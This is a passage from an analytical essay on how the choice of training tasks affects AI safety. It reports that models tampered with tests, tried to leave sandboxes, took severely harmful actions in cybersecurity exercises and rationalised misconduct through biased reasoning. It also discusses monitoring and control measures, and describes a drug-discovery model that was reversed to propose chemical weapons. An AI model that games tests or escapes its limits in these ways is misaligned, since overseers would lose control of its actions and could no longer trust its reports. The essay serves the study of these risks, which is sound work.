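Anthropic says training environments that a model can cheat in, or can't solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. Impossible tasks are especially harmful. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task, of which 95 are honest and five try to tamper with the tests. If the task is solvable, 40% of the honest attempts succeed.

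| Environment | Honest attempts rewarded | Cheating attempts rewarded | Cheating as a share of rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable, with secure tests | 38 | 0 | 0% |
| Solvable, but the model can alter the tests | 38 | 5 | 12% |
| Impossible to solve honestly, and the model can alter the tests | 0 | 5 | 100% |

If the task is solvable but the tests aren't secure, cheating makes up 5% of the attempts but 12% of the rewarded ones, so training will tend to make it more common. If the task is impossible, cheating is the only behavior that training can strengthen.

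This kind of vetting selects for tasks in which honest work is the only way to earn the reward, whether or not the subject is harmless. A well-built exercise in finding security flaws would pass, but an exercise in booking train tickets would fail if its payment page were broken and the model could earn the reward by faking a receipt.

### Excluding tasks by defect or by topic

Anthropic gave more evidence on this in September 2026, in an assessment of the three incidents it had disclosed in July and a fourth it found later. Some of the evidence came from ordinary computer tasks on simulated websites. Flaws in these environments sometimes made the intended solution unavailable, and the model would then try reckless or dishonest actions and justify them on the grounds that the setting was simulated. In one exercise it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. Such behaviour appeared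 in about one in 4,000 training episodes of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these environments, which a developer who excluded only hacking tasks would have kept.

However, Anthropic also says that cybersecurity evaluations are unusually likely to produce the behaviour seen in the incidents. These evaluations favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times. If a model does something dangerous in one run in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that it will do so at least once in 5,000 runs. Evaluations don't normally change a model's weights, but an RL environment built from the same exercise would reward the same persistence. That persistence may be useful when the obstacle is part of the exercise, but harmful when it is a limit the model should respect.

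Anthropic then tested its models in simulated situations where they couldn't finish the task within its limits. Some were cybersecurity exercises, and others involved software engineering, data work and maintaining computer systems. The table shows how often five of the models went beyond those limits.

| Model | Cybersecurity exercise: took a severely harmful action | Other coding tasks: tried to leave the sandbox |
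|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

This conduct isn't confined to cybersecurity, but the results suggest that the subject can matter. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox in the coding tasks, but it took a severely harmful action in a third of the cybersecurity runs. Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more often in the coding tasks than in the cybersecurity runs. The columns count different actions, so they don't measure the effect of the subject precisely. Anthropic also warns that the automated tester in the cybersecurity exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. A version of each task with an honest solution would help show how much of the misconduct came from making the task impossible.

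The real incidents don't show which of the two causes matters either. All four happened in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including ones from RL and many evaluations on other subjects, and found no other case as severe, which is some evidence that the subject matters. But the cybersecurity evaluations were also defective, because their instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and didn't specify which systems they were allowed to touch.

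A defect in a task is still a better reason to remove it from training than its topic. A defect directly affects which behavior earns reward, and a developer can often fix it without losing the task. Banning a topic removes sound tasks along with broken ones and leaves broken tasks on other topics in place. The topic is more useful for judging how much damage a missed defect could do. A model that learns recklessness while booking tickets is more dangerous if it can also break into computers, so it makes sense to start by checking the tasks that teach such skills and to isolate those tasks more strictly.

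### Rewarding a model for stopping

In its assessment, Anthropic found no single root cause in training. It looked especially for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. Mild forms appeared in 1.7% to 4.1% of training episodes across five models, depending on the model and stage of training. The rate didn't rise consistently during training, which suggests that the environments weren't consistently rewarding biased reasoning. Anthropic says it doesn't know how closely these mild cases relate to the severe one in the Mythos 5 incident.

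It had more success reducing the problem. Some of its alignment environments (training environments designed to teach good conduct) make an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason, such as a missing permission. The model earns reward only if it accepts that it can't finish and doesn't try to get around the obstacle. In the programming example, training would reward only the attempts in which the model stops, so an impossible task would no longer favour cheating.

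To test the effect, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through RL and continued its training with more of these alignment environments. It then scored the severity of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the copy with the extra training 2.8. The comparison used only a small set of simulated scenarios, but it supports the view that training can teach a model when to give up.

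Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early environments of this kind and another without them. Its staff found the second much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but Anthropic considered the difference normal variation between training runs and released that version. It now says that leaving the environments out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The second version also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the environments.

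The episode shows how commercial pressure can affect vetting even when every environment works as intended. A developer that judges training by user satisfaction may remove the tasks that teach a model to stop, because users like a model that keeps going.

### Securing a domain without giving it up

OpenAI responded to similar problems by putting stricter limits on work in one domain. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and early tests suggested that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI says this level includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

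OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August. It now requires its strictest security for work involving Astra or its specialised cyber models, and for all other cyber-related workloads, such as training runs and tests. These workloads must be more strongly isolated from the internet and from other systems. Many stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

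Automated monitors also check models' internal activity, actions and written reasoning. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between jobs.

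OpenAI uses a job's topic to decide how much protection the job needs, not whether to do it. In September, it said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened these protections, and that it now considered them sufficient for release.

OpenAI has commercial reasons to keep working on cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities. The same skills that help an attacker find a weakness can help a defender fix it first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its limits will also block some legitimate defensive work. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's view that a flat refusal is rarely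 the right response to requests about cybersecurity and biology, and that models should help with legitimate requests while withholding details that could enable harm.

Developers also need to measure dangerous abilities. OpenAI could not have judged whether Astra was near the Critical level without testing it on difficult cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic lowers its safeguards for some testers because the safeguards would hide what a model can do. The need to measure these abilities is a strong reason to keep the tests, but a weaker reason to train models on the same subject. Developers would still need the tests if they dropped cybersecurity from training, since general training in programming can also produce the skill.

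The companies that expect to profit from the domain also decide when their safeguards are good enough. This makes outside checks more important, though it doesn't mean the companies' decisions are wrong.

### What outsiders have been able to check

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said its models seemed to have believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considered it only "somewhat unlikely" that its training had produced pervasive misalignment it didn't know about.

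Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, independently investigate the four incidents. The first agreement was for eight weeks and covered transcripts and interviews with staff. METR had apparently not published its findings by the end of November 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter METR review, relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

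METR's access has since improved. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had received access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A report on training environments could be redacted as heavily, since their design is commercially valuable.

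The UK AI Security Institute has evidence from a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 went outside its permitted area after failing at its assigned task, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*. In follow-up work, telling the model explicitly that a real person was on the receiving end did not make its attacks less frequent. This supports Anthropic's concern about tasks that a model can't complete honestly, although it doesn't show which part of training was responsible.

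Newer models appear to cheat less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan compared models from several developers in 25 scenarios and found reward-hacking rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two recent Claude models scored 4.1%. Anthropic also found in its own tests that its newest models rarely misused files or login details outside their sandboxes. However, Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the company couldn't fully explain the improvement and that the models often suspected a test. Better vetting of environments or other changes in training may have contributed to these results.

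## Domains that leave people out

A model can write notes to "the reviewer", or suspect that a task is a test, only if it knows something about the people who train it. Some researchers would rather train powerful systems only on mathematics, science and engineering, mainly because these domains leave out that knowledge. A system that has never learned how people think should find it hard to deceive them, even if its goals are bad.

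### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this approach STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools (methods for reading what a network computes internally) to make sure the model's computation concerns only those problems.

He applies the same four tests to every proposal. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that pursued the goal its training rewards. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that actually pursues that goal. Training competitiveness is whether a team that is ahead could do the training without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

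STEM AI is probably not outer aligned. The best possible solver of scientific problems would benefit from gaining resources and staying switched on, as Omohundro argued about chess, and this would put it in conflict with people. Hubinger therefore looks to inner alignment for safety, hoping that training would produce a model that considers only the problems it is given and so never arrives at such plans. But such a model could still build a second model to help solve those problems, and the second model might consider the outside world.

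Hubinger suggests two ways to deal with this. Developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for ways to achieve an objective. Or they could allow such searches but make sure they are myopic, meaning that the model picks each output by a fixed standard and not by its later consequences. A myopic prover would write the next step that best met its standard, and would have no reason to prefer a step that led someone to give it more computers. Hubinger thinks either condition may be easier to enforce in a model that knows nothing about people, because modelling an agent can make a model more like an agent itself.

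In 2020 Hubinger could not tell how well machine learning would handle hard scientific problems compared with language. He expected STEM AI's ban on thinking about people to rule out many uses, but thought that advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than everything else advanced AI might provide. His main worry about its usefulness is that it could not help to make later systems safe, because aligning an AI with people involves thinking about them. STEM AI is the only one of his 11 proposals that forbids this. Its inventions might therefore make dangerous systems easier to build without doing the same for safe ones. Developers could aim it at technologies that might help with alignment, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, but Hubinger doubts this would work.

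### A plan that looks good

Hubinger refers to a 2019 argument by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant for the benefits of leaving people out. They are mainly concerned about systems that model human judgement, for instance by predicting whether people will approve of an outcome. People's approval is only a rough guide to what they would want if they had all the facts and enough time to think.

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a city that wants an AI to design its transit system. Engineers first test the AI on data from invented cities, including some very odd ones. The plans look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant say that the engineers' confidence should depend on whether the AI models human judgement. If it doesn't, a plan probably looks good because it is good, but if it does, the plan may look good because the AI worked out what the engineers would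 like. They compare this to an exam, which is a better test of students who studied the subject than of students who studied past papers.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the engineers approve 90% of good plans from any designer. They approve 10% of bad plans from a designer that knows nothing about the engineers, but 80% of bad plans from one that knows what they like.

| Designer | Good plans in every 100 | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Share of approved plans that are good |
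|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the engineers | 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Knows what the engineers like | 20 | 18 | 64 | 22% |
| Knows what the engineers like and designs better | 70 | 63 | 24 | 72% |

Approval raises the chance that the ignorant designer's plan is good from 20% to 69%. For the equally skilled designer that knows what the engineers like, approval raises it only from 20% to 22%. If knowledge of people also makes a designer much better at its job, its approved plans can be slightly better than the ignorant designer's. But the inspection still adds almost no information, so the city would be relying on the designer's skill, which the inspection was meant to test.

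Even when a system knows nothing about the engineers who inspect its plans, their inspection isn't completely independent. Engineers who see a strange plan will change the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may keep a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker than the pressure within a system that models its judges. Engineers reject a version only occasionally, while such a system can use its model of them every time it searches for a plan.

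They also expect programming mistakes to do less harm in a system that knows little about people. OpenAI had a small accident in 2019 while fine-tuning its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text people rated lowest. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the change also flipped the sign of a penalty, so the text stayed natural. OpenAI had told its raters to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. The same mistake in a theorem prover would presumably have produced bad proofs.

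If a mistake left a much more powerful system pursuing a goal endlessly, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that goal be solving puzzles than something defined by human preferences. A puzzle-solver might kill people by taking the resources they need, but it would have no particular reason to make them suffer.

### What an ignorant system can't do

The city still has to tell the AI what it wants, which gives the AI information about people. Choosing one plan out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers, since each answer can halve the number of plans left. Suppose four of those answers come from travel times, reliability and cost, which the engineers can specify without describing anyone's preferences. The AI then has 64 plans left and no basis for choosing among them. Some of these might strand night workers or cut a neighbourhood in two, and a system that knew more about people could have ruled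 those out.

Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. They say it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use. Someone would have to turn each useful task into a precise one that doesn't depend on human judgement. To keep human models out altogether, only people, or other systems without human models, could do this work. They also admit that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

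One critic challenged the claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them. He imagined a data scientist who wants to help the police by predicting which crimes detectives will solve. The program would learn something about criminals, but nobody would worry that it was close to committing the perfect crime.

In a 2021 discussion with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant later explained the claim in a way that avoids this objection. He uses "close" to mean hard for an overseer to tell apart. He thinks researchers might learn, perhaps after 20 years of work, to look inside a network and see whether it is working on physics or modelling people. But he sees no hope of telling whether a network is modelling people to help them or to manipulate them. If a system's work never requires it to model people, an overseer has only the easier task of checking whether it is doing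 so.

Shah's main objection is that keeping information about people out of a system would also limit how closely people could oversee it. Developers can reward a system only for its results, or they can also have people judge how it reached them. Judging its reasoning can reveal a system that gets the right answers in a dangerous way, but it also gives the system a lot of information about people. Shah first argued that how much a system learns about people depends much more on its task than on the source of its feedback, but Garrabrant persuaded him that feedback on reasoning matters too. Shah then guessed, using made-up figures, that such feedback might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, but a sales system's by only 1%, because selling already requires so much. This kind of oversight would therefore make the most difference in domains where a system could otherwise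 have learned little about people.

Garrabrant replied that both approaches are risky. A system that learns physics by trial and error, with nobody judging its reasoning, may come to reason in ways people can't follow, while one that people guide closely may learn to manipulate them. He wasn't sure which danger was greater, and he wanted researchers to work on both approaches because neither satisfied him.

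Different kinds of protection are worth trying because they may not fail together. If three safety measures each have a 60% chance of preventing an accident and fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three depend on the same model of human values and fail together, the chance is only 60%. Measures that don't need such a model, such as isolating a system or penalising large effects, may therefore be useful even when a system has one.

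Shah also expects ignorance to offer less protection as systems improve. He mostly accepts that a system somewhat more capable than people would struggle to trick them if it knew nothing about them. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the world, including people. Garrabrant agrees that nobody should rely on ignorance forever. He would use such systems for a limited time to develop a technology that makes the rest of the problem easier, such as brain scanning. He gives the plan a small but significant chance of success, while Shah considers the approach based on human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to work.

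Shah still supports part of the wider proposal to choose an AI's work carefully, and thinks it is worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which require much more knowledge of people. He disagrees with Garrabrant mainly about whether safety researchers should put effort into building advanced AI without human models.

### AlphaFold and the archive of proteins

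Shah expected that a system could learn to do some scientific tasks without learning from people, and gave AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example. But he bet against anyone training a system to reason well about science in general this way. He thought it would be far easier to copy how people reason than to have a system discover reasoning through something like evolution.

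AlphaFold is still a good example. According to *Structural biology*, the training data for AlphaFold 2 came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held more than 170,000 structures. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer version that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. It learned from the same archive and from structures that an earlier version had predicted. Users give it molecular sequences and chemical formulas, and it returns the positions of atoms. The training the paper describes involves no human prose.

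AlphaFold 3's tests also come close to the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant want. In one, the researchers trained a version of the model on structures released by September 2019, then tested it on 428 structures from 2021 or later, each showing a protein with a small molecule attached. A prediction counted as correct if it put the small molecule within about two ten-billionths of a metre of its measured position, so the result didn't depend on whether anyone liked the prediction. AlphaFold 3 did much better than standard software, even though that software had extra information from the measured structures.

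However, a system that knows nothing about people can still make convincing mistakes. Some parts of proteins have no fixed shape, and AlphaFold 3 tends to invent plausible-looking structures for them. Abramson and colleagues greatly reduced this by training it on an earlier version's predictions, which show such parts as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 usually gives the remaining invented structures very low confidence scores, so a careful user can spot them. Its training didn't reward it for fooling anyone, but its errors still show why people need to check an ignorant system's work. In the transit example, the engineers also approved some of the ignorant designer's bad plans.

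The archive does contain some information about people, because it records what biologists chose to study and how they worked. For example, some of its structures include chemicals that experimenters add to help molecules form crystals. Abramson and colleagues exclude these chemicals from AlphaFold 3's predictions. But a model could learn little from this kind of information about how to persuade someone.

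AlphaFold shows that a system can be very useful to science without learning from human text. But it can't choose a disease to study, plan an experiment or prove a theorem, so it doesn't show that a general STEM AI is possible. A system that knows nothing about people could also still produce something harmful, since a model that designs medicines may also be able to design poisons.

### AlphaProof and the translator

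AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, does something closer to the reasoning that Shah and Garrabrant discussed. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system had together solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof's training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

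| Stage | What the network learned from | Where human language came in |
|---|---|---|
| First training | About 300 billion tokens (pieces of words or symbols) of public code and mathematical text | The text itself |
| Fine-tuning | About 300,000 steps from proofs in Mathlib, a shared Lean library | People wrote the proofs |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts at about 80 million formal problems | A version of Gemini translated them from about 1 million problems in ordinary language |
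| Extra practice for a hard problem | Its own attempts at variants of that problem | Gemini wrote many of the variants, guided by 791 examples |

AlphaProof learned most of its skill from its own attempts, and only 10% of its training data during reinforcement learning came from the human proofs in Mathlib. But Hubert and colleagues call the first stage of its training an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller collection of formal proofs, which supports Shah's view that it is easier to start from human reasoning. Translating problems took about 100,000 days of work for one of Google's AI chips, compared with 80,000 for the main stage of reinforcement learning.

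AlphaProof probably learned something about people from this material, since programmers leave comments for one another and textbooks explain things to students. It presumably learned much less than it would have from novels, news and conversations. Like the closed theorem prover described earlier, it had no incentive to flatter anyone, because its reward depended only on finding short proofs that Lean accepted.

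The case for withholding information about people from a theorem prover is weaker when Lean checks the proofs, because Lean rejects an invalid step however persuasive it might be to a person. Withholding that information is more valuable in tasks like transit design, where people have to judge the result, but these tasks are also the hardest to specify without it.

Lean can't check whether a formal problem means the same as the original in ordinary language. Before the Olympiad, a panel of experts found that the Gemini translator got only 60% of 50 representative competition problems right on its first attempt. Mistranslations did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving any valid formal statement. But someone who wanted an answer to the original problem could get a valid proof of a different statement. For the competition, experts translated the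 problems by hand.

DeepMind divided the work between a prover that handles formal statements and a general-purpose model that handles human language. This falls short of Kumar and Garrabrant's standard, because the translator contains a model of humans. It may still be safer than a single system that does everything, since the prover can output only proof steps, which Lean checks. The human judgement is then concentrated in the translation, so people need to check that part most carefully.

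### The general-purpose models of 2026

General-purpose models, not specialized provers like AlphaProof, produced the major mathematical results of 2026. Such models are usually trained first on human text of every kind, so they contain knowledge about people whether or not a proof needs it. This partly answers the question that Hubinger left open in 2020. Machine learning can solve very hard mathematical problems, but the developers whose systems did so didn't have to restrict them to mathematics and had little reason to.

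Their success doesn't show that training on text about people makes a model better at mathematics. The models differ from AlphaProof in many other ways, including size. AlphaProof's network has only 3 billion parameters, and a much larger network trained only on formal mathematics and scientific measurements might do as well. Comparing two large models, one trained with text about people and one without, would be a better test, though removing a subject from the training data has drawbacks.

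Human knowledge may be hard to avoid in deciding what mathematics is worth studying. Hubert and colleagues say that AlphaProof works within a fixed library of concepts, while research also requires mathematicians to invent new ones. They say it is an open question how to give an AI a sense of which ideas are interesting or beautiful. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that anyone will care about the theorem. A prover that knew nothing about mathematicians could still settle their questions, but the mathematicians would have to choose which ones to ask.

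## How abilities spread beyond the intended domain

An AI system built only for harmless work may still develop harmful abilities or be adapted for harm. Training a model on one kind of task can make it better at another. People can also reverse a finished system's objective, or copy its training method and apply it in their own field. Choosing training tasks carefully is meant to control what a system learns, so it offers little protection against people who do either of these things.

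### From simple games to mathematics

In 2025, two research teams tested whether abilities carry over to other domains by training models on simple games and then giving them mathematics problems. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used noughts and crosses, a negotiation game, and Kuhn Poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck. Each model played against itself and received a reward only when a game ended: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

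The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, with some in science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they fine-tuned copies of the models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table shows average scores on the eight tests.

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After playing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
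| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, gained 8 to 10.5 points. Llama, already trained to follow instructions, gained 2, and the DeepSeek model, already trained on reasoning, gained 1.4. The games may therefore have taught the base models habits that most finished models already have.

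Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model's average to 43.4%, nearly as high as training on all three games together. Good players of Kuhn Poker sometimes bluff, so a developer who excluded every game that rewards deception would have lost most of this improvement in mathematics.

To find out what had carried over from games to mathematics, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for three habits in the models' written reasoning. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, presumably because fewer mathematics problems call for it. Skills also spread unevenly between games. When models each trained on a single game played one another at Pig Dice, which none of them had practised, the poker model won 91.7% of the time and the negotiation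 model 1.1%.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a small grid. In the other game, the model had to determine whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After training on both, its average score rose from 47.7% to 50.6% in mathematics, from 44.8% to 57.1% in geometry, and from 54.9% to 81.7% on arithmetic questions about pictures of blocks.

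These gains depended on the training method. Fine-tuning the model to imitate correct answers from the same Snake data lowered its mathematics score to 38.0% and its geometry score to 32.1%. Reinforcement learning with random moves marked as correct left its mathematics score almost unchanged, at 47.5%.

The game instructions also included mathematical hints written by another model, such as to find the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Training on Snake alone raised the mathematics score to 49.4% with these hints, but only to 48.0% without them, barely above the starting score. The geometry score still rose to 50.1% without the hints, so the game itself seems to have taught the model something about space.

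Even between video games, skills transferred unevenly. The model's total score on seven Atari games it had never practised rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0 and its Pong score didn't change. A developer therefore can't assume that a skill will stay within its intended domain, or predict from the subject alone which other tasks it will affect.

### Claude Mythos Preview and computer security

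General training may produce dangerous skills as well as harmless ones such as better geometry. The most prominent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit security flaws as well as it does. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a programme to give defenders early access to the model, offers the same explanation.

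In one test, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous leading model, tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then had it attempt a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

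The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The model failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. By May, a newer version had completed both, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

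Skill in programming plausibly leads to skill in attacking programs, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding what makes the program misbehave. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A developer could exclude every exercise in attacking computers from training and still teach the model much of the skill through ordinary debugging.

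Beren Millidge (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts Anthropic's account and suspects that the company used reinforcement learning to train the model directly on cyberattacks. Computer security suits this kind of training because there is plenty of software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than inventing one. He also points out that the model improved far more in security than in most other subjects, which he takes as a sign of targeted training. But he calls his view highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

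Other evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview rose above the earlier trend on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. That suggests a broad improvement, but Millidge also expects a larger model to improve broadly, and attributes the jump in security to extra training. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. If so, the ability doesn't depend on something unique to Anthropic, but both companies could have trained for it.

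Unlike Millidge, Anthropic knows what it trained the model on. However, "explicitly" doesn't rule out security exercises as a small part of a larger programme. The best test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with security tasks and one without. Neither Carlini and colleagues' report nor the Glasswing announcement includes such a comparison.

Leaving security tasks out of training would not have prevented the ability if Anthropic is right, but it might have, at least in Mythos Preview, if Millidge is right. However, he thinks that ordinary coding skills gave the model the starting point it needed, and that others could probably add similar security training to openly available models within a year. If so, a developer that left out security tasks would only delay the ability until someone else included them.

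### Reversing a drug-discovery system

A system can also become dangerous without learning a new skill. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe an example in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used an AI model to propose molecules that might become medicines. The model's scoring normally penalised predicted toxicity, but the company's researchers changed it to favour toxicity for a conference on the security risks of new technology. In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including known chemical weapons.

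The researchers made none of these molecules, and the model's predictions about new ones could have been wrong. Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to produce it and get past legal controls. The 40,000 figure therefore measures how quickly the model could search, not how many usable weapons it found.

Reversing an objective may take very little work. Suppose a route planner scores each route as minus its travel time in minutes, minus 100 times the probability of an accident. A 30-minute route with a 1% risk scores −31, and a 25-minute route with a 20% risk scores −45, so the planner chooses the safer one. If someone changes the second minus sign to a plus, the scores become −29 and −5, and the planner chooses the dangerous route. This change requires no new information about roads, because the planner already needed the accident probabilities to avoid dangerous routes.

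This is a serious problem for the proposal to choose peaceful work. Drug discovery belongs to medicine, one of Goertzel's favoured occupations, and the company's system produced the list without a model of humans or plans of its own. The designers could have removed its ability to predict toxicity, but then it couldn't have avoided toxic molecules when looking for medicines.

Reversing a system's reward is most dangerous when the system has learned to measure some harm accurately and can search for ways to change it. A theorem prover with its reward reversed would just produce bad proofs.

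### Methods from games in other fields

Researchers can also take a method from a harmless system and use it to train a new system in another field. They need a published description of the method, enough computing power and a way to score success in the new field, so restricting access to the original system doesn't prevent this.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It combined a neural network that suggested promising moves with a search that looked ahead. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi and colleagues (2022) adapted this method to find faster ways to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Computers do this constantly, and multiplying two matrices takes many smaller multiplications. Their system, AlphaTensor, treated the search for a shorter procedure as a single-player game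 in which each move stood for one multiplication and the player tried to finish in as few moves as possible.

Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications with the method taught in schools, and took 49 with the best earlier general method. AlphaTensor found a way to do it in 47 when the arithmetic uses only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The learning method carried over from chess, so AlphaTensor didn't need a network that had already learned the game.

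Methods used to play video games have also spread to language models. OpenAI introduced a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation in 2017 and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The company then used it to train OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the battle game Dota 2 in 2019. In 2022, it used the same algorithm to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions in a way that people liked.

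Methods can also spread from games to weapons. In 2020, the American defence research agency DARPA held a simulated air combat contest. An agent that the company Heron Systems had trained by reinforcement learning beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. DARPA has also supported research on less violent games, including *SPIRAL*, which lists the agency among its funders.

Methods from games work best where a system can practise easily and a computer can score the result. Air combat has good simulators, and a computer can quickly check whether a cyberattack worked. Caring for an elderly person is much harder to simulate, and no simple score measures the quality of care. Methods from games may therefore spread more easily to some dangerous work than to the work that Goertzel recommends.

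### The coin at the end of the level

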